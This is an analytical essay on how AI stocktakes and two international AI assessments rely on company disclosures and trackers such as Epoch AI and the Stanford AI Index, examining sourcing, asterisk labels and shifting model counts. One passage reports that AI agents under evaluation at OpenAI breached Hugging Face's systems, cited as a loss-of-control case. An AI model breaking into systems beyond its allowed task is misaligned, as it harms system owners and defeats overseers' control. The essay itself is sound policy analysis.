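# How an International AI Assessment Depends on Company Disclosures and Independent Trackers

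## What an AI stocktake would need to know, and who holds the data

In international policy, a stocktake is a review that governments repeat at set intervals to assess their collective progress and the conditions they face. The best-known example is part of the Paris Agreement on climate change, whose members must hold one every five years, according to *Delivering on the Targets and Signals from the First Global Stocktake* (2026), a paper from the US climate policy group C2ES. The first ended in 2023, and the second runs from November 2026 to November 2028. *The second global stocktake*, a page from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), divides the work into three stages: collecting and synthesising information, a technical assessment of collective progress towards the agreement's long-term goals, and a discussion of what the findings imply.

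AI has no such exercise. The closest equivalents are two scientific assessments, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026).

Governments could easily copy the three stages for an AI stocktake, but choosing what to measure progress against would be harder. The Paris Agreement gives assessors goals, above all a limit on the rise in global temperature, and governments have agreed on no counterpart for AI. A government that fears losing control of advanced systems wants progress on different measures from a government with no data centres of its own. Even for danger alone, there is no obvious scale. *The Closing Window (2026)*, a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that benchmarks (standard tests of what a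 model can do) often miss important capabilities. That makes it hard to turn a score into a level of risk, and harder still to draw a red line.

So an AI stocktake would have to use indicators, which are separate quantities that assessors track over time without combining them into a single total. Small versions already exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the readiness of 24 countries to govern the most advanced AI on 22 secondary indicators. It finds that most of these countries take part in international mechanisms, but few share information routinely or hold joint exercises. However, the ratings are based on public information, so a country that tests models in secret looks much like one that does not test them.

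### Who sees each quantity first

Six kinds of indicator would cover most of what a stocktake needs.

| Kind of indicator | A quantity to follow | Who observes it first |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model | The developer and the data centre's operator |
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of mathematics, coding or hacking | The developer, often before release |
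| Safety practice | Whether a developer ran the tests its own policy requires, and what they showed | The developer |
| Incidents | Number and severity of harms and near misses | The victim, a user, or the company whose logs record the event |
| Use | Weekly users, and what they use the system for | The company that runs the service |
| Money | Revenue, and spending on chips and data centres | The company, then its investors |

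Companies appear in every row, and their earlier access matters most for capabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. An outsider who tests every model on the day of its release therefore still misses the most capable systems.

To assess safety practice, a stocktake would need to know whether companies keep their published commitments, which is harder to establish than how many companies have made them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document describing how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues find little outside assessment of whether companies follow these frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audit exists.

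The evidence about an AI incident can be split between companies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the case, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises. Because OpenAI was running the agents and Hugging Face owned the systems they broke into, anyone reconstructing the event from outside needs evidence from both.

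Published estimates of AI use define it differently. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using "leading AI systems" each week at 700 million or more in February 2026; the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put weekly users of "conversational AI" at over a billion in July. Some of the difference may come from growth and some from wording, but the two numbers alone don't show how much comes from each. People can also download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own machines without its maker knowing. Nobody has a figure for this use, so companies could not disclose one.

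Some of what governments want to know does not fit in any row of the table. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a later brief from the UN panel, cautions that numbers for computing power, models and training measure only part of a country's capacity, which also depends on expertise and relevant data.

### Four kinds of source

An assessor can get the figures that do exist by four routes. One is *developer disclosure*, the information a company releases about its own models, operations or finances, voluntarily or because a law requires it, such as anonymised statistics on how people use a chatbot. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists these statistics among the ways to monitor a system after release, and adds that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Two companies' statistics may therefore not be comparable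 even when both companies report honestly.

A *tracker estimate* is a number that an organisation outside the companies works out from whatever evidence it can find. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, estimates the cost of training well-known models this way, and Bengio and colleagues reprint its estimates for 2012 to 2025.

*Outside measurement* means that someone other than the developer runs the test. METR, a research group, measures the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete, based on the time a human programmer would need. The UN panel's report cites a finding that this length has been doubling every four to seven months. Such results don't rely on the developer's own claims, but the tester needs access to the model, and only the developer can grant access to an unreleased one.

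An *official record* is a document that a government or international body produces in the course of its work, such as a statute, a register or a vote. One example is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN panel. Anyone can check that the Assembly adopted it on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Such records are strong evidence of what governments did, but weaker evidence of what happens inside companies, because there they usually begin with the company's own account. Under EU law, for instance, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents, and the regulator's record will start from what the provider wrote. The legal duty makes it riskier for providers to stay silent or lie, which is valuable, but it does not mean that officials witness the incidents themselves.

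Developer disclosures and tracker estimates often aren't separate evidence, because trackers build on what companies publish. A model qualifies for Epoch AI's list of "notable" models through record benchmark results, more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, over a million monthly users, or a training cost above $1 million. If a company publishes no paper, test scores, user numbers or costs, its model may still get on the list, but only if Epoch's staff find the evidence some other way. The dependence is plainer in a dataset on how 2,972 companies govern their use of AI, even though its compilers, UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, are independent of those companies. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, they drew on public disclosures and on companies' answers to a survey.

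Triangulation means checking a figure against others that different people obtained by different methods. To do this, an assessor needs to know each figure's provenance, which is where it came from and what each person along the way did to it. Suppose a developer announces a training cost and a tracker lists nearly the same cost. The match supports the announced cost if the tracker worked from chip counts and rental prices, but it adds no evidence if the tracker copied the announcement and adjusted for inflation.

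### Why so much stays inside the companies

Economists speak of information asymmetry when one party knows things that matter to another, and the other cannot cheaply find them out. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to AI developers, who know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Policymakers often know none of this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is blunter. Some disclosures are mandatory, it allows, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without independent assessment of the kind that medicines and aircraft go through, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". (The panel cites Bengio and colleagues for this, so the two assessments amount to rather less than two opinions.)

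In most sciences, an outsider who distrusts a result can repeat the experiment, but almost no one can do this with a leading AI model because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding information. Bengio and colleagues write that companies keep training data private to protect intellectual property, keep a competitive advantage and make models more secure. A rival could copy a good method for selecting data, and an attacker could exploit a detailed account of a model's defences. Users' conversations are also private. Secrecy can also make test scores more meaningful, because models can memorise published answers and score well without the skill being tested. Evaluators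 therefore increasingly keep their questions private, although this means fewer people can check the scores.

But companies can also stay silent about things they would merely prefer not to discuss. Bengio and colleagues give the example of training on copyrighted or unlicensed material; an embarrassing test result would be another. Outsiders can't tell from an empty cell in a table whether a company is protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment. Selective non-disclosure, in which developers withhold results because of what they show, also biases the published data. If developers tend to leave out their worst results, the average of the published results makes the industry look better than it is, and collecting more of the same kind of data won't correct the bias.

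A company can disclose a fact to someone without publishing it. It may have a good reason not to tell competitors how much computing power it owns, but no good reason to withhold the number from a regulator bound to confidentiality, or to refuse to publish a range.

Proposals for obtaining company data differ on whether disclosure should be voluntary or mandatory. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, rely on voluntary disclosure. They write that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and may share more of it if they are consulted regularly. They therefore recommend an industry advisory council that would meet at least three times a year, alongside an expert committee closed to anyone with current industry ties. This would keep the committee independent while giving it people to question, but a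 company could attend every meeting and still withhold damaging information. *The Closing Window* argues that governments should require domestic developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and should protect employees who blow the whistle. A legal requirement also covers companies unwilling to volunteer information, but only where the government has jurisdiction, and the paper accepts that governments must also track progress in other countries.

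### Two assessments without the power to demand evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 people write it, and more than 100 experts contribute, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta comment on a draft, but the writers have full discretion over the text. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, covering evidence published before December 2025. The report synthesises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. It has no basis in statute or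 treaty, so companies can decline its writers' requests for evidence.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal footing but no more power on this point. The General Assembly appoints its 40 members for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They first met in March 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published a preliminary report by 1 July. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the panel's launch announcement. The panel can also issue thematic briefs between annual reports.

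In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly gave the panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and confined it to non-military matters, which excludes any systems held by armed forces. The panel may set up working groups and "consult informally with external experts". None of the resolution's twelve paragraphs lets it request documents, question staff or inspect a model, and none creates the industry council that Morse and colleagues had recommended. The only paragraph that mentions the private sector encourages it, along with states and foundations, to support the panel through voluntary contributions. When the panel took up the Hugging Face breach, it could therefore use only what the companies and outside investigators had published or chose to hand over, and it could not compel them to disclose the rest.

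Anyone who builds a stocktake from such material has three questions to put to each figure.

*Can someone check it?* Some checks are much stronger than others. Bengio and colleagues give the national shares of notable models for 2024 as 64.5% for the United States, 24.2% for China and 12.3% for everyone else. Those add up to 101%, so a reader can tell that there is an error, but can't tell from the percentages whether the underlying count missed a model.

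When a company doesn't report a figure, an assessor can sometimes still set bounds on the total. Suppose four companies report computing power of 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, and a fifth reports nothing but can own at most 50, given the chips it has bought. The total is then between 100 and 150 units, which may be good enough. This method doesn't work for a safety test that a company ran but never disclosed, because there are no purchases from which to infer it.

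A stocktake could lose its sources. A company that publishes voluntarily can stop whenever it chooses, including when its numbers get worse. Trackers depend on funders, as does the UN panel, which thanks three governments and one foundation for the money and help that made its first report possible. The UN General Assembly has left open whether the panel will continue and may take up the question at its eighty-second session.

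## What the two international AI assessments rest on

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) and the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both summarise other people's work, so their figures are only as good as their sources. The *International AI Safety Report* marks the sources that come from AI companies, but the UN report lists 386 references without marking which ones do, even though it warns governments about companies that test their own products.

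### The asterisk in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk after the number of any *industry-affiliated reference*, meaning a source published by a for-profit AI company or written mostly by company staff, so readers can spot company evidence without turning to the reference list. For example, the claim that leading models score over 80% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, cites reference 14*. The report's list of AI systems gives the same reference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the score comes from Google's own account of its models.

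The rule has at least one gap. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, and PaLM-E, a robotics model, both came largely from Google's laboratories, yet neither reference has an asterisk. The AlphaFold 3 paper appeared in a scientific journal and the PaLM-E paper at an academic conference. This suggests that in practice the authorship test applies only to preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Peer review may catch errors, but it doesn't change who employed the researchers or who decided to publish.

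The share of marked references varies greatly by subject. The counts below include references in charts, tables and boxes, with each reference counted once per row.

| Part of the report | References | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capabilities | 88 | 32 | 36% |
| Cyberattacks | 92 | 32 | 35% |
| Technical and institutional challenges | 124 | 15 | 12% |
| All references numbered 1–230, 442–527 and 872–1,059 | 504 | 139 | 28% |

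The last row covers most of the first chapter, the section on cyberattacks and the opening of the chapter on risk management. These parts aren't a random sample, so 28% is only a rough estimate for the full list of more than a thousand entries.

The share in the third row is low because that section covers what outsiders don't know, including the information asymmetries between developers and everyone else, and companies seldom publish papers about what they withhold. Researchers have shown that removing certain material before training can keep a model from learning about biological threats, for instance. Bengio and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't tell whether its developer took that precaution. Secrecy about training data also makes capability scores harder to interpret, because most developers neither track nor disclose whether a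 model saw a test's questions during training.

Bengio and colleagues report some improvement since their first edition. China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as incident reporting, disclosure of safety procedures and protection for whistleblowers. These measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

In the section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues rely mostly on companies for evidence that criminals and governments use AI in real attacks. The table of attack trends draws on 14 sources, and 11 of them have an asterisk. The section has plenty of outside evidence that AI can find flaws in software. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. Three of the four benchmarks in the section's chart also come from sources without an asterisk.

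This is hard to avoid, because AI companies and security firms hold the logs. Bengio and colleagues handle it fairly well in their prose. They write, for example, that "one AI developer reported" an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work, which makes clear that the claim comes from a company. They also caution that a rise in attacks could have causes other than AI.

### What the asterisk leaves out

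Readers can't tell from the asterisk how much weight to give a source. Bengio and colleagues report that programmers with AI assistants finish certain tasks 20–30% faster, and two of their three sources for this have asterisks. They also cite a study without an asterisk in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed it had sped them up. The tasks and the programmers differed between the studies, and one of the sources for the speed-up has no asterisk, so company bias isn't necessarily the reason for the different results.

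Bengio and colleagues also do not correct company figures, and a standard discount seems unlikely to work because companies sometimes understate what their models can do. The report notes that outside testers have reportedly drawn stronger hacking performance out of some models than pre-release tests had shown, by surrounding the models with better software. Automatically marking down every company score would make such underestimates worse.

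The label also misses company data that reaches the report through a tracker. Epoch AI supplied the charts of benchmark scores, training compute, training costs and company revenue. The chart of notable models by country comes from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual compilation of AI statistics, which uses Epoch AI's definition of "notable". None of these charts has an asterisk, because the asterisk depends on who published a figure and neither publisher is a for-profit AI company. But outsiders can't directly observe a private company's revenue, so any estimate of it must start from information that the company, its investors or its staff disclosed or leaked.

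### Who wrote and reviewed it

The *International AI Safety Report* names 18 industry reviewers. Besides the best-known American developers, they include Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Hugging Face, the Korean companies Naver and LG AI Research, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. No Chinese developer is among them, although the report's list of AI systems includes DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and several other Chinese models. Companies on the list had a chance to correct mistakes about themselves and to argue against passages they disliked. The report names the reviewers without printing their comments, so a reader can't see what any of them asked for. About 30 civil-society organisations also reviewed the draft. (One of these, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry.)

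Some of the report's writers also produce the data in it. Nestor Maslej, one of its four core writers, was the first author of the 2025 AI Index, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI belongs to the writing group. The informal reviewers include Raymond Perrault, a co-author of the AI Index, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who writes for Epoch AI. These people know the weaknesses of the datasets better than almost anyone, but they are also less likely than an outsider to decide that a dataset isn't good enough to use. Readers can take this into account because Bengio and colleagues print each writer's affiliation next to the name.

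The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists its 40 members by name and country but not by employer. Three of them are also listed as contributors to the *International AI Safety Report*: Bengio and the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir. The panel's reference list includes the 2026 safety report twice, and an update from 2025. This overlap is another reason to be careful about treating agreement between the two assessments as confirmation.

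### Where the UN panel's headline figures come from

Most of the UN panel's best-known numbers come from a few trackers. All three of its charts of trends over time use data that Epoch AI published. One of these charts presents two signs that progress is speeding up, based on Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks and METR's measurements of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. The panel adapted both halves of the chart from a single Epoch AI page. METR's measurements are a separate source of data, but Epoch AI decided where each trend changed pace, so the two signs are not fully independent.

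The table below sorts the main figures by the kind of evidence behind them. Its sources include Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. The sources also include Sber, a Russian bank that develops AI, and Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors, who compiled data on the world's largest known AI computing clusters.

| Figure in the panel's report | Source | Kind of evidence |
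|---|---|---|
| The software tasks that agents can complete double in length every four to seven months | METR | Outside measurement |
| The best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 | Epoch AI | Tracker's record of published scores |
| The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Scale AI | Leaderboard run by a commercial firm |
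| In 2025 the US produced 59 notable models, China 35 and the rest of the world 13 | AI Index | Tracker's count |
| The US has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters | Pilz and co-authors | Tracker estimate |
| AI companies' annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to over $70 billion | Epoch AI | Tracker's compilation of company figures |
| Over a billion people use conversational AI each week | OpenAI and other providers | Company claims, combined by the panel |
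| AI generates 75% of developers' new code | Google | Company claim |
| A health assistant reaches 93% diagnostic accuracy | Trade magazine article on Sber's product | Company claim, at second hand |

The three company claims at the bottom all lost some detail when they were included in the report. The executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the figure of a billion weekly users without a source. The closest thing to a source is a footnote 25 pages later, which says that OpenAI reports almost a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone and that other providers report hundreds of millions. The reference for OpenAI's number is a company communication that accompanied a $110 billion funding round, when a company wants its user numbers to look good. The footnote adds that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms. Adding up the companies' numbers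 would count anyone who uses two chatbots twice. The total is still quite likely above a billion, since OpenAI alone reports almost that many, but the summary doesn't disclose that the panel had to infer it.

For the second claim, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". The source is a blog post in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described his own company, but the panel applies the figure to AI developers in general.

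The health example describes Sber's product only as an assistant in "a national digital health application" and reports that it beat a comparable foreign system, which scored 85%. A reader has to look up the reference, which is to a magazine, to learn that the product is Sber's.

Of the panel's 386 references, 20 name an AI company as author or publisher. Ten of these describe open models, and four are companies' policies for managing dangerous capabilities. It is reasonable to cite a company for the contents of its own policy. The other six are the Google post, the OpenAI communication, Scale AI's leaderboard and three publications by Anthropic, two of them about its model Mythos. The count of 20 is a minimum because it excludes papers that company staff published under their own names, such as a study of the environmental impact of Google's AI services. It therefore can't be compared with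 the 28% for the *International AI Safety Report*, which was counted under a rule that includes many such papers.

### The box on dangerous cyber capabilities

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses Anthropic's Mythos in a two-page box on the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a preview of the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The Panel reports that advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security and a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program. It also reports that they turned known flaws in Linux into working attacks, helped the makers of Firefox find many more bugs, and scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation.

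The box's three citations are to Anthropic's announcement, a blog post by Mozilla (the maker of Firefox), and the 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, which supports a remark about biological threats. Of the five results, only the one about Firefox has a citation. The box presents the other four as facts, and a reader has to infer from the announcement that they probably came from Anthropic.

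The panel could have found better sources for some of this. Maintainers of open-source software normally publish the repair when someone reports a flaw, so their records could confirm that a flaw existed and how old it was. Those records couldn't confirm how much human help the model had, which matters more for judging the danger. Outside researchers designed CyberGym, but the box doesn't identify who ran the test. That would be useful to know, because a developer can run an outside benchmark on its own model and choose which result to publish.

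Mozilla's evidence is stronger because it counted fixes to its own product. According to the panel, Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. (The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but the increase is at least 1,300% by its own figures.) However, Mozilla needed access to the model to do this work, and a partner with early access may be reluctant to criticise the company that granted it.

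*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* (2026), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, is harsher. It calls the evidence for the box a closed circle of self-interested documents, although the box doesn't cite one of the three documents it lists. It also accuses the panel of ignoring contrary evidence. It says the security company AISLE reproduced Anthropic's showcase findings, including the flaw in the secure operating system, with eight open-weight models. If so, Mythos may be less exceptional than the box implies. But finding a flaw after someone has announced it can be much easier than finding it first, so the significance of the result depends on how much AISLE told the models about where to look. Either way, the panel had good reason to mention the dispute, because its mandate includes recording scientific disagreement.

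### Does the panel rely on what it warns against?

The week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a wider criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the panel names its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They would also like the report to show where members disagreed, since it offers only a broad consensus. They don't oppose the idea of a panel, and the article discloses that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

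The panel warns that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models and choose most of the results that government experts see. Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel can't call this a structural weakness and then use the same kind of evidence "without stating how it corrects for it". They say the panel's capability claims rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and the doubling time for agents' tasks.

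The doubling time is a poor example of a developer's claim. METR chose the tasks, estimated how long they take people and scored the AI agents itself. Developers built the agents, but the results are still METR's own. METR does depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which could affect what it tests and when, but this is a weaker dependence than publishing a developer's own result. Tucker and colleagues also call the doubling time a forecast, although it describes past measurements. The panel makes a forecast when it extends the trend and writes that agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

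Some of the benchmark scores are better described as "developer-adjacent". Scale AI's leaderboard ranks models built by its largest customers, one of which owns almost half the company. Epoch AI's chart shows the "best published score" at each date, which may come from an outside test or a developer's announcement, and doesn't indicate which.

If the panel deleted every figure that relies on a company's own claims, it would lose its total for weekly users, the share of code that AI writes, the Sber example and most of the box on Mythos. It could still support its broad finding that capabilities are rising quickly, because METR's measurements and at least some of the benchmark scores would remain. Tucker and colleagues therefore overstate how much of the capability evidence comes from developers. But they are right about the method, because the panel never explains how it decides whether to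 believe a company, and it presents METR's measurements and Anthropic's findings in much the same tone.

The best defence of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that it had no power to demand evidence and only about three months between its first meeting and publication. If it had left out everything that only companies knew, it would have said almost nothing about Mythos when governments most needed to hear about it. The panel also shows some caution, warning that companies exaggerate their use of AI, particularly when they blame layoffs on it.

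The panel describes its independence mostly in terms of its members. In the press release for the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls them "independent of any government, company or institution". According to the report, each has also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These protections are worthwhile, but they don't address the objection about evidence that Tucker and colleagues raised a week later. If an independent scientist repeats a company's number, the company is still the only source for it. In the same press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, says that the realities in the report are now "independently verified". He was talking about unequal access to AI's benefits, not hacking, but on that subject too the panel had reviewed published evidence and had verified nothing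 itself.

The panel used company evidence because it lacked time and powers, but it could still have marked that evidence with an asterisk, which takes no legal authority and very little work. The missing labels matter most for people who read only the executive summary, which has no references. According to flyingpenguin, the UN released the summary in all six of its official languages but the full report only in English and French. If so, a ministry that works in Arabic or Spanish would see the figure of a billion users but not its footnote.

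Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish its method for assessing evidence and settling disagreements, release records of its deliberations, and state how confident it is in each finding. They also propose full declarations of interests by members, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding so that no donor's money is tied to a particular output. Of these proposals, publishing the method would do the most to answer their objection about company evidence, and the panel could do it without asking any government.

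### A rule against taking a company's word alone

flyingpenguin proposes something stricter: no claim about what an AI system can do should enter a UN scientific assessment if the only citation is to the company selling it. For models that anyone can use, this would cost little. Bengio and colleagues take their written GPQA score from Google, for example, but Epoch AI's scores on the hardest part of the same test appear in a chart on the next page. Writers who had to look for a second source would often find one. Companies would also have more reason to let outsiders test their models, because an untested claim would no longer earn a place in the report.

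As worded, however, the rule would let weak claims through. The Sber figure already has a citation to a magazine, which counts as a source other than the company. It wouldn't get an asterisk either, since the magazine isn't an AI company. But a second publication can repeat a claim without checking it, and outside checking is what matters. The rule also covers only capabilities. OpenAI's user numbers and Google's share of AI-written code are claims about use, so they would remain even with little or no outside evidence.

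The rule would also exclude some claims that governments ought to hear. When a company restricts a model because it considers the model dangerous, hardly anyone else can test it, so an assessment would have to ignore the most worrying systems. Similarly, a company that finds in its logs that a hostile state has used its chatbot for hacking may be the only witness. It isn't clear whether companies' incentives make such reports more or less trustworthy, since the reports are bad publicity, but calling a model dangerous also advertises how powerful it is.

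Under a better rule, an assessment could include claims that only a company can support, but would keep them separate from other evidence. It would name the company in the sentence itself, as in "Anthropic reports", and state whether anyone outside the company had been able to check the claim. It would leave the claim out of trend lines and executive summaries until someone outside had checked it. The panel could then have kept its box on Mythos by attributing Anthropic's results to Anthropic and the Firefox count to Mozilla, and noting what AISLE says it reproduced. It would also have presented the 75% of new code as a figure about Google.

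## Epoch AI and the Stanford AI Index: counting models and estimating hidden computing power

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports 59 notable AI models in 2025 for the United States, 35 for China and 13 for the rest of the world. To check this count of published models, readers need to know who did the counting and what they counted, but the panel's reference gives only part of that information.

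### One count in three publications

The panel took the figure from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the ninth edition of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HAI took its list of models from Epoch AI's database and sorted them by country. The national shares for 2024 in Bengio and colleagues come from an earlier AI Index, and so from the same database.

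An official who compared the panel's count of 59 with the AI Index and Epoch AI's data would find that all three agree, but this would rule out little more than a copying mistake. If Epoch AI's staff had overlooked ten Chinese models, the same ten would be missing from all three publications. To check the count independently, somebody would have to compile a second list from different records, such as a government's register of AI services.

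The figure also changed slightly before it reached the UN. Stanford HAI credits a country with a model if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so a model whose paper has authors at American and Chinese institutions counts once for each country. That is why 59, 35 and 13 add up to 107, although the database held only 102 notable models for 2025.

The panel got its 13 by adding up the rest of Stanford HAI's chart, which has eight models from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Including Hong Kong in the "rest of the world" is odd for a UN report, because the UN treats it as part of China. Stanford HAI notes that the chart covers a selection of places, so the 13 may be incomplete.

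### The count keeps moving

Stanford HAI released the AI Index on 13 April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026). The first version of its chapter *Research and Development* (Stanford HAI, 2026) listed 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. The version that lists 59 from the United States and 35 from China uses a copy of Epoch AI's database from 22 April, so Stanford HAI must have replaced the chapter after publishing it.

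| Notable models of 2025 | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | 12 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 |
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Other places in the chart | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of the places | 89 | 107 |
| Models in the database | 95 | 102 |

The database gained seven models in ten weeks, but the number of country credits rose by eighteen. Seven new models could account for that only if nearly all were international collaborations, so it is more likely that existing models were assigned a country. At least six had none in the first version, possibly because Epoch AI labels some organisations "multinational" instead of naming a country. If existing models were assigned countries, some of the nine additional American models were already in the database.

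The United States had 1.67 times as many models as China in the first version and 1.69 times as many in the second, a smaller change than in either country's count. But the revision reversed the comparison with the previous year. Stanford HAI wrote in April that 2025 had brought fewer notable models than 2024, which was true when its charts showed 95 for 2025 and 98 for 2024. The revised charts show 102 for 2025 and 98 for 2024, but the sentence is still there.

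Both versions have the same title and year, and the panel didn't specify in its reference which one it used. Two ministries could therefore cite the same publication for different numbers if one quoted the AI Index on the day of its release and the other quoted it in July. Besides changing the model count, Stanford HAI also lowered its comparison for the water consumed by OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the drinking needs of 12 million people to those of 1.2 million.

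Figures for earlier years also change. The 2024 shares in the *International AI Safety Report*, which add up to 101%, help show by how much. A commentary on the AI Index from Fudan University gives the 2024 counts as 40 American and 15 Chinese models. If those 40 models are the report's 64.5% American share, there were 62 in total. Fifteen out of 62 is 24.2%, which matches the report, but the remaining seven are 11.3%, and the report gives 12.3%. That figure looks like a typo. The commentary also contains errors, such as dating the AI Index's count of 362 AI incidents to 2026 instead of 2025, but no whole number of models out of 62 comes to 12.3%, so a typo is probably the right explanation.

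By the 2026 edition, the total for 2024 had grown from 62 to 98. These totals aren't quite comparable, because the 62 comes from a breakdown by country that can omit some models and count others twice, but most of the increase probably reflects models that Epoch AI added late. Counts for recent years will therefore tend to look low compared with earlier ones, regardless of what companies do. Epoch AI's forecast *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes a slight fall since 2021 in the yearly number of notable models with known training compute. One of its three scenarios assumes that late reporting explains the entire fall.

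A stocktake could reduce this problem by comparing counts taken at the same point after each year ended. It would compare the 2025 count as of April 2026 with the 2024 count as of spring 2025. On that basis, the sum of the country credits rose from 62 to 107, whereas Stanford HAI described a decline. Changes in the entry rules or in how models are assigned to countries may account for part of the rise.

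### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, lists the entry rules. The database includes a model if it learns from data, somebody actually trained it, and reliable documents show that it exists. To count as notable, the model must also qualify through its benchmark results, citations, historical significance, users or training cost, or Epoch AI's staff must judge it at least as notable as models that do.

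The citation threshold is 5,000 in the documentation but 1,000 on Epoch AI's data page, which presumably gives an older version of the rule. The cost threshold is $1 million in 2023 prices or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater, so it can rise over time. A model that cost $2 million could have qualified on cost a few years ago but probably would not today, when the most expensive models cost hundreds of millions. So even if the staff found every model immediately, counts from different years would not measure quite the same thing.

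The tests also leave much to judgement. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can waive the benchmark requirement. They accepted GraphCast, a weather model, because its developers had compared it with other forecasting models on a weather database. They also usually list only the largest version of a family of models.

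This is a reasonable way to build a dataset for studying the history of AI, which is what researchers mostly use it for, but it is less suitable for ranking countries. Epoch AI finds new models by watching the news, the leading laboratories and the benchmarks. It aims to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. That delay could explain why South Korea's count rose by 60% between the two versions of the AI Index while the American and Chinese counts rose by less than 20%, although South Korea's increase was only three models, which is weak evidence. Stanford HAI warns readers that the dataset is "not a census of all AI models", but the UN panel gives the numbers without this warning.

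A different selection of models can reverse the ranking. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a working paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, draws on Epoch AI's data and counts 164 "frontier" models in 2025, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. The paper can't have used Epoch AI's own label for frontier models, which covers models that were among the top five by training compute when they came out, because Epoch AI has given that label to only 138 models from all years.

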